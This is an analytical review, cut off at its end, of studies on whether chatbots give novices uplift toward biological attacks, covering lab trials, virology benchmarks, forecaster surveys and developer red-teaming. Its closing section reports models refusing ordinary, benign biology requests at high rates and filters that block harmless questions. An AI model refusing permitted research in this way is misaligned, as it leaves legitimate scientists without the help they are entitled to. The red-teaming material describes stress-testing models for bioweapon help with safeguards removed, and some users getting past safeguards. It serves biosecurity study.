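Effective altruists debated the essay in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*. One participant thought the essay's most serious charge was that Open Philanthropy was either supervising research badly or deliberately paying for propaganda, but was not sure the charge was true.

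The critics were right that these experiments could not justify a ban. One team that had run a similar exercise with an open model publicly agreed that, without a comparison group, it had not shown that current open models significantly increased the risk, though it still expected later models to do so. That concession makes overconfidence a more likely explanation than deliberate propaganda, at least in this team's case.

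RAND then made the missing comparison by having teams of experts play malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack (*Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Among the 45 participants, whose knowledge of biology and AI varied, the teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, 2024). RAND concluded that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

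Days later, OpenAI published a larger study of its own model, GPT-4. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each completed five written research tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Outside experts graded the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used the model. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

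A result that isn't significant could easily have arisen by chance, but that does not mean the true effect is zero. With about 25 people in each comparison group, OpenAI could have detected only a very large benefit. It also noted that nobody had established how large an improvement would be dangerous. The biologists gained more than the students, but only the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the study could not show whether expertise or the missing safeguards explained the difference.

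*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed these studies and stated the skeptics' case most fully. It found that the available evidence did not support popular fears about chatbots or biological AI models. It also noted that three of the four chatbot studies it compared had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so the results were less independent than they looked.

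They mainly argued, as Guerra later did about RAND's tests, that information is only an early step toward an attack. No study had linked a chatbot's answers to success at the later steps. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, likewise expected a lack of tacit knowledge, materials and equipment to hinder most people who tried to use AI for biotechnology.

Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Skeptics take such a number as a sign that the barriers are high. Esvelt, one of the sources Peppin and colleagues cited for the number, has argued that thousands of capable people are already too many.

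The review by Peppin and colleagues is convincing about what the early studies failed to show, but less convincing when it treats small studies without significant results as evidence that chatbots add no meaningful risk. Its emphasis on the limits of biological AI models also became outdated quickly, as Samuel King's group announced its AI-designed phages nine months later.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

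Peppin and colleagues had asked for experiments that tested more than access to information. A nonprofit called Active Site ran one between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and chatbots.

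The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The chatbot group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main test was whether a participant could complete three tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The virus was a type that doctors use in gene therapy, so nobody handled a pandemic pathogen. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

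A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, but the comparison could also have missed a real benefit. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of novices would succeed without chatbots and 40 percent with them. Far fewer succeeded, so by their calculation the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6 percent success rate to about 12 percent) and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17 percent). By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 600 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling.

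Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. That would raise a 20 percent success rate to about 28 percent.

The 95 percent interval for this estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 26 percent reduction to more than a doubling. The analysis gave an 85.5 percent probability that chatbots helped at all. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

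Skeptics can read the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge and practical difficulties still protect the public. Nearly everyone failed, even though participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, as an attacker would, and the DNA task was simpler than normal. The chatbots often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the chatbot users' opinion of the technology fell during the study. People who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

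Those who warn about AI-enabled bioweapons can point out that the chatbot group made more progress than the internet group, even though few people finished. The chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Those who warn can argue that, with more time, some might have completed the whole sequence.

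More than half of the novices in the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore be a weaker barrier than skeptics assume, with or without AI.

The trial suggests that a very large average benefit is unlikely for novices using those models, and that a modest one is more likely than not. But nearly all the models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

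The trial doesn't show that current models are harmless, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. But the 2025 models had already done very well on written biology tests, and few of the people using them finished the laboratory tasks. Anyone who says that newer models are much better at biology therefore still has to show that the improvement helps a novice in the laboratory.

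The trial also has little bearing on trained attackers, who worried most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed more than novices did.

The trial's funding is relevant to the charge of propaganda. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Each had a representative on the board that advised on the trial's design, but neither controlled the design. The board also authorized publication, even though the result did little to support the companies' warnings.

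### A larger benefit on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that chatbots helped novices much more when they only had to answer questions or write code. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with chatbots and without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming and design tasks, usually one each, with or without chatbots. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

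After statistical adjustment, chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the chatbot users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. Although the chatbot users still got most answers wrong, they outscored human experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered.

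Chatbots helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which every participant received the most important scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that chatbots made no difference there because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, much of chatbots' value to a novice may come from finding the right information, which is the benefit that early skeptics doubted. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, so this explanation is uncertain.

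Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of chatbot users did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They infer that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The evidence does not establish this, because users who did not mention a safeguard may never have encountered one.

The two 2026 studies used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better technology can't explain the larger effect. The kind of task probably explains much of it. A novice at a computer only has to submit the right answer, while a novice in a laboratory must also recognize that it is right and carry it out by hand. Only ten people produced the results on six of the eight sets, which is another reason for caution.

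Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers and governments must either show that AI models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or greatly strengthen the safeguards. They place the burden of proof on the people releasing the models, while Thorstad places it on the people who claim that a risk is high. The two sides can therefore accept the same figures and still disagree, because an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 does not prove either that chatbots are dangerous or that they are safe.

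### How developers classify their models

AI companies have largely accepted the burden that Zhang and colleagues assign them, at least in their own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI apply stronger safeguards to models they classify as riskier. In May 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 at its AI Safety Level 3, partly because novices using the model in the company's trials had made notably better plans for acquiring a bioweapon. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk category for biology.

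The companies have since become less willing to rule out serious uplift. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic did not believe the model needed Level 4, which the company had not yet fully defined, but said it was unsure how improvements on its tests would translate into the real world.

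These classifications are decisions about precautions, so a company may assign a higher level because it can no longer show that the danger is small, even if it has not measured a greater danger outside its tests.

The precautions also restrict legitimate use. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. The company reduced these mistakes by about 85 percent in August, according to Hindustan Times, but The Irish Times reported in September that Fable still passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

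Anthropic benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open models, but it loses business when its own product refuses biologists' requests. That loss weakens the charge that the warnings merely serve closed AI companies. Some skeptics have commercial interests too. Several contributors to the paper by Peppin and colleagues worked for Cohere or Mistral, which both publish the weights of some of their models. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, but they do not show which side is right.

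Some precautions make sense whether or not the warnings are exaggerated. David Manheim, who runs an organization concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. He and Batalis both wanted to fix basic gaps in biosecurity. The leaders of several AI companies have asked Congress to require DNA screening, which would hinder attackers equally whether they had learned from a textbook or a chatbot.

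Whether to release a powerful model's weights depends much more on who is right, because a developer that relied on the 2025 trial could not take the model back if later studies found a large benefit to attackers.

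## Whose expertise counts in judging the risk

Officials deciding how to treat a powerful AI model usually can't run the experiments themselves, so they must choose which experts to believe. The communities disagree about what qualifies a person to judge the risk. Life scientists look for laboratory experience, and security agencies look for access to intelligence. Many effective altruists trust people with a record of accurate forecasts, while AI developers rely on people who know how to measure what a model can do.

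Working biologists know how often experiments fail, and why. They tend to discount the views of people who don't, which is partly why an oversight official warned newcomers against saying "gain-of-function" to a virologist. But few biologists have studied people who want to cause an epidemic, and someone who has practiced a technique for 20 years may misjudge how well a beginner would do.

Intelligence analysts can sometimes learn what a foreign government or terrorist group intends, which no experiment would reveal. Their record on biological weapons is mixed. Western agencies greatly underestimated the Soviet program until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons factories, relying heavily on a defector's false story. Outsiders could not check either judgment at the time.

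Forecasters are practiced at combining evidence from different fields into a probability, but they depend on others for the biology. AI evaluators can remove a model's safeguards, see what information it can provide and track how fast it improves. They less often see whether anyone can use that information in a laboratory.

### What weapons programs found hard to teach

The main historical argument that biological weapons are difficult to make is based on tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, made this argument in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. As George Mason University (2024) summarized her view, knowledge is a bigger obstacle than materials, and expertise in civilian biology does not easily turn into weapons expertise.

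In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explained that even well-funded governments struggled to make bioweapons. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had written instructions but still needed experienced people from older facilities and years of adjustment. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

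Kathleen Vogel, who also studied the H5N1 dispute, found the same difficulty in open science. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail, and many people took this as proof that anyone could do it. Vogel found that the work depended on an extract of human cells that even experienced laboratory staff had trouble making consistently from a written protocol.

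Some tacit knowledge is physical. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle and sense memory that delicate procedures require and that people learn from a mentor at the bench. Some belongs to a team, since specialists in growing, processing and storing an organism have to solve problems together. Secrecy makes this collaboration harder for attackers and defenders alike, because people who can't talk freely learn less from one another.

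Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects a lack of skill to remain a barrier to biological attacks despite AI, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. People have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would make skill unnecessary, and so far they have been wrong. But the record of attacks is too short to show that a lack of skill is what prevents them.

Experts also disagree about the history. One expert, whom Franz and Alexanian interviewed anonymously for 80,000 Hours, doubted that needing tacit knowledge was a high barrier even 20 or 30 years ago. The expert complained that a book on the Soviet program had relied on former weapons scientists, who naturally exaggerate how special their skills were. That is a fair criticism of interviews, but it doesn't explain Aum Shinrikyo's failure or the difficulties with poliovirus, where nobody was defending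 a career in weapons. The expert added that much of the evidence is classified, so readers can't tell how strong the rest of the case is.

Another interviewee took the opposite view, saying that learning the steps might take ten hours with Google and one hour with ChatGPT, but that months or years of work would remain. Franz and Alexanian chose interviewees they considered trustworthy and established in the field, so credentials alone won't settle the disagreement.

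### The reply that AI can troubleshoot

Some knowledge is called tacit only because nobody has written it down, such as what usually kills a particular cell culture. Other tacit knowledge, such as how hard to press a pipette, has to be learned through practice. A mentor supplies both kinds. A chatbot might supply a good deal of the first, especially if a user can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong.

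Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, went further in an 80,000 Hours interview with a section headed "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". His interviewer, Wiblin, presented the AI-designed phages as one of many signs that AI is breaking down the barriers to biological weapons. Skilled scientists built and tested the phages, so although they are good evidence about design, they are poor evidence about tacit knowledge.

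The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes the middle position that AI might not transform the risk but could still gradually lower the barrier, particularly as laboratories automate and standardize their work. This seems the most defensible view for now, and it leaves the size of the effect to be measured.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measures how well a person or a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Chow (2025) reported in *New Lab Partner* that its makers came from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote and validated its 322 questions, many of which include images. They tried to write questions that a web search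 would not answer.

Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. The virologists who took the test answered questions in their own specialties. According to Zhang et al., who used the same kind of expert baseline, the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except chatbots and colleagues. They averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of them on questions in their own fields.

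The all-or-nothing marking makes both scores look low and magnifies the difference between them. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries on a question with four statements, and about once in 1,024 on a question with ten. If every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one independently with the same accuracy, the average virologist's score of 22.1 percent would mean getting about 78 percent of the statements right (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22), and o3's 43.8 percent would mean about 87 percent. On those assumptions, o3 was clearly better than the average virologist but did not know twice as much.

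Newer models have scored higher. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 percent. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent, and human experts scored 21.1 percent. These results can't be compared directly with o3's because the questions differ. The comparison also left out the leading closed models. Some models do much worse. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that one open model was only about level with the human experts.

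A high score shows that a model can answer a well-posed question, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it does not cover turning a virus into a weapon. Reflection AI cautions that the score does not measure whether a model is willing to give harmful help, or whether its help improves anyone's laboratory work.

People may also fail to get a model's best answers out of it. On a sample of the questions, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.7 percent with chatbots and 5.1 percent without. With chatbots, they outscored the experts, but on most of the study's tests the best chatbot alone did better than novices with chatbots. Kimi K3 scored 50.5 percent on the virology test, but in Reflection AI's small trial, eight of the ten novices who used it got zero for a written plan to reconstruct a historical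 virus.

It is also difficult for human experts to mark models that outscore them. If a model gives a better answer than the virologists who wrote the question, the test marks that answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues think even experts are losing the ability to evaluate these models reliably.

### What experts and superforecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, used the virology test in a 2025 survey about AI and epidemics, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants were 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

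Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 330. It rose to 1.5 percent, or about 1 in 67, when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test. The institute called the superforecasters' results similar.

The two groups had disagreed more in an earlier tournament on threats to humanity. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reported that superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1 percent and the experts' was 0.85 percent. Only 14 biorisk experts completed the survey before the tournament, and the organizers had recruited some experts because they studied catastrophic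 risks, which may mean they worry more than most biologists.

In the 2025 survey, both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Participants may have imagined that a model able to pass the test would be much more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be, so the risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent. When the institute later surveyed a different group about a similar kind of epidemic, the median estimate was again 0.3 percent, even though o3 had passed the test months before.

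*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes that later survey, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
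|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest from the truth. They may have been thinking of supervised students, but the trial's participants had no supervision. The groups were small, however, and the differences were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the same ranking appeared in more than 75 percent of the samples, so the ranking is plausible but far from certain.

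The virologists' answers also show that laboratory experience did not make people in this survey more skeptical of what chatbots could do for a beginner. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* makes a common complaint that the people who understand the risk best work in laboratories and government and rarely write about it publicly, which leaves the discussion to advocates with a reason to stress the worst case. The complaint may be right about who speaks publicly, but the survey gives no sign that those with laboratory experience are less worried about chatbots helping beginners.

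In the first survey, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would excel at a written test, and in the second they overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of whether they were complacent or alarmist.

### Why a good forecasting record may not carry over

Superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as whether a government will fall, which lets them learn from their mistakes over many predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the earlier tournament's estimates as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, because the participants had good records, access to experts and a reason to try hard. These may well be the best estimates available, but nobody has been able to check whether people who forecast elections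 well are also good at forecasting catastrophes.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs hardly helps to settle which expert is right. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The probability of ten years without one is 97 percent under the first estimate (0.997¹⁰) and 86 percent under the second (0.985¹⁰). Ten quiet years would therefore be only 1.13 times as likely if the first expert were right. It would take about 190 quiet years for that ratio to reach 10, and the technology would change many times before then.

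Even an epidemic might not settle the argument. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and people still dispute whether COVID-19 began with an accident. Forecasters would need to agree on how the epidemic began before anyone could score their forecasts.

### How outsiders could compare rival experts

Experts' risk estimates are easier to check when they are broken into steps. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this to convert AI test results into an estimate of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar median estimates, though all were very uncertain. The method matters more than the agreement because it lets readers see which assumption most affects the estimate and who is qualified to judge it. For example, a virologist can judge how often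 a beginner would fail in the laboratory, but an intelligence analyst is better placed to estimate how many people would try.

Experts could also predict the results of laboratory trials, as the respondents in Parry and colleagues' survey did. After learning the 2025 results, those respondents expected 7 percent of novices with chatbots to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in one in 2030. A repeat would show whether they had overcorrected. Predicting trials accurately would still be limited evidence that someone can judge the risk of an epidemic. The respondents who had best predicted the first trial gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18 percent, not far below the whole group's 0.3 percent.

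Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they copied one another, so outsiders need to know whether experts who make the same claim reached it separately. After respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together, which could reflect better evidence, conformity or both. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees said that senior people in biosecurity are often overconfident about their threat models and that others defer to them too readily. Another had seen claims from respected figures go unquestioned for years.

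Classified evidence is the hardest to weigh. Agencies could let scientists outside government who have security clearances and no stake in the program examine it and publish a judgment of how well it supports the official conclusion. The public would still have to trust those scientists, but would not have to rely on the agency's word alone.

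## Working together to test AI models for biological risk

Hardly anyone is an expert in virology, terrorism and machine learning at once, so a company that wants to know whether its AI model could help someone start an epidemic has to bring different experts together. Anthropic was among the first to do this when it asked the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to red-team its models in 2023. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) described the project for a US Senate forum that December. Later tests have had much the same stages, and the communities' different habits cause problems at each one.

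### Agreeing on a threat model

To decide what would count as dangerous, Anthropic and its experts first asked what kind of information could cause harm, how someone would have to combine it, and how often a model would need to get it right, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Accuracy matters because an attacker would need many correct answers. If a task took ten of them and a model had an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

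Other developers write threat models too. OpenAI commits in its safety framework to maintaining one for each type of severe harm it tracks (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

Gryphon later held workshops for Anthropic in which more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed the kinds of misuse that worried them most and the gaps in knowledge that now prevent that misuse. This conflicts with Bakerlee and Alexanian's advice that even trusted groups should not brainstorm new threats. However, they make allowances for people who can put hazardous information to good use, and Anthropic could, because it wanted to train its models not to help with misuse. The experts also raised dangers that a company thinking only about weapons might have missed, such as damage to ecosystems.

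The need-to-know rule can cause the opposite problem. If a company shows its threat model only to senior staff, the biologists who write the test can't tell which attacker to have in mind. Casagrande reported that models could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training and less-trained people with laboratory problems. A question that reveals one kind of help may not reveal the other, because what baffles a beginner is often routine for a virologist.

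### Writing questions that outsiders can't read

Gryphon wrote several dozen questions about the stages of an attack, but Casagrande gave the senators only a "high-level summary of what can be shared publicly". A life scientist would normally want to read the questions before trusting the result. Companies have reason to withhold them, because a good list could guide an attacker, and a developer might accidentally train a later model on published questions, which would inflate that model's score.

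In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their tests in spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports included a sample question. Anthropic, for example, had used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons from the consultancy Deloitte, which had acquired Gryphon's business the year before. Readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult planning.

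Even a single example with some words blacked out would have helped. In its 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI had published a sample answer with gray bars over parts of the text.

Researchers can also publish a fingerprint of each hidden question. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench* for 15 harmful requests they thought any well-designed model should refuse. Someone who obtains the text through an approved channel can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the wording hasn't changed. But people without the text can't use the fingerprint to judge whether the question was a good one.

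### Comparing the model with biologists

A test score is hard to interpret unless readers know how well people do on the same test. Machine-learning developers usually compare a new model with older ones, as Google DeepMind did in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report showed that the model had improved on its predecessors but gave no scores for human experts.

Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers for comparison. Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the rest. However, the comparison on the virology test favored the model, because it had to pick one correct answer while the virologists had to identify all of them.

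Even a proper comparison can be hard to summarize, because an average score can hide differences between tasks. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet outperformed human experts on questions about DNA cloning but did worse than them at interpreting scientific figures.

### Running the model

The testers must also decide whether to switch off the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stay on, a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. In 2023 Anthropic gave its experts a secure version without the monitoring it used for the public, and they spent more than 150 hours on it over six months. Biologists without that access can't repeat the test, which is the usual way to check a scientific result.

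Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least once, and some critical ones nearly always. Gryphon also tested versions that imitated models from months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk.

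Biologists can recognize a wrong answer from a chatbot, but they may not know how to get a good one. Casagrande thought this might have affected an experiment Gryphon ran with RAND, because many participants were unfamiliar with the technology.

All of this is harder because AI companies tend to release models quickly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that testers often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. They propose a checklist for reporting these tests and ask companies to disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release.

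Government testers have begun to get early access too. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that the institute and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had done similar work on Anthropic's safeguards.

### Deciding what the result means

Collaborators on a project can describe its result differently. Casagrande told the senators that in the experiment with RAND, teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. He called this preliminary because there were few teams. But RAND (2024), which appears to describe the same experiment, reported no significant difference in the plans' scores.

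Both accounts could be accurate. An advantage in one part of the plans might have been too small to change their overall scores, or it might have disappeared in the final analysis. The two organizations do not appear to have quarreled over the difference. But a senator who heard only the first account would have had more reason to worry than one who read the published report.

The format of a test can also hide an improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model chose one answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, one of the test's makers, later ran both models on the harder version that it recommends, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier format could not distinguish between models that were already good at it. In OpenAI's defense, SecureBio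 published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

Laboratory experiments would reveal more about AI models' biological risk than written questions can. In a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, said that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of RAND added that safety concerns often rule out the most relevant experiments, such as asking volunteers to build a new influenza virus with AI.

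### Deciding what to publish

In 2023 Anthropic called the details of its findings "highly sensitive". It briefed governments and other AI companies on them but gave the public only general conclusions. One was that its models probably gave an attacker little extra help at the time, but that help was growing fast and could become a serious risk within two to three years. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards less than two years later, but this was its own precaution and does not independently confirm the forecast.

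McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise between scientific openness and secrecy. A company would leave sensitive details out of its public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the report. Readers, who couldn't see those details, would then rely on the independent body's judgment as well as the company's.

NIST's agreements with AI developers allow for classified work. A company could therefore learn of a weakness that it is not allowed to explain to most of its own biologists, who might be the people best able to fix it.

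Casagrande wanted larger experiments to show exactly which information from a chatbot helps an attacker most. Developers would need to know this to design precise safeguards, but publishing it would be dangerous because attackers could use it too.

The need for secrecy does not justify everything the companies left out of their reports. Reed and colleagues summarized 23 criteria and found that at least one of the three reports from 2025 partly or fully met each of 16, but that no report met the other seven. No company had specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, though companies could usually do so without revealing dangerous biology. The three researchers had helped write the checklist. It appeared after the reports, so the companies had not broken any promise to follow it.

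### When a model refuses ordinary biology

Companies use these tests to decide which safeguards to add, and those safeguards affect biologists who had no part in the testing. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Weidener and colleagues measured this in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. Within each set, the task stayed the same but the protein changed. The benign version concerned an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the tightest controls. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

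| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6 percent of the benign requests, such as a request for a protein that binds to EGFR, a human protein that many cancer drugs target. Frequent refusal is therefore a choice that only some developers make. Refusal rates also depended on the task. Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of those to design an enzyme.

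Some laboratories now use a chatbot to run a chain of other programs, and if the chatbot refuses one step, the whole job stops.

To measure how well a model tells dual-use requests from benign ones, Weidener and colleagues subtracted the share of benign requests it refused from the share of dual-use requests it refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787. Claude's score fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, and Opus 4.7 scored lower because it refused more of the benign ones.

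The combined score counts refusing a dual-use request as a success, which is questionable because those requests were also legitimate research. A scientist who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may well be developing a treatment, and would see a refusal as a failure. The benign column is therefore much better evidence of excessive caution than the combined score.

Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had encountered such refusals themselves, so they were hardly neutral. They also used other AI models to classify most of the answers. But they published the 141 main requests, so a skeptical developer can repeat the measurement.

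Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with overly strict filters because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Users complained that harmless questions set off the filters and that some sessions stopped halfway through a task. One joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

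In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts, and health and classroom questions then got through far more often. But Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which Anthropic named as Claude Opus 5 and The Irish Times later reported as Opus 4.8. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

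### How companies vet biologists

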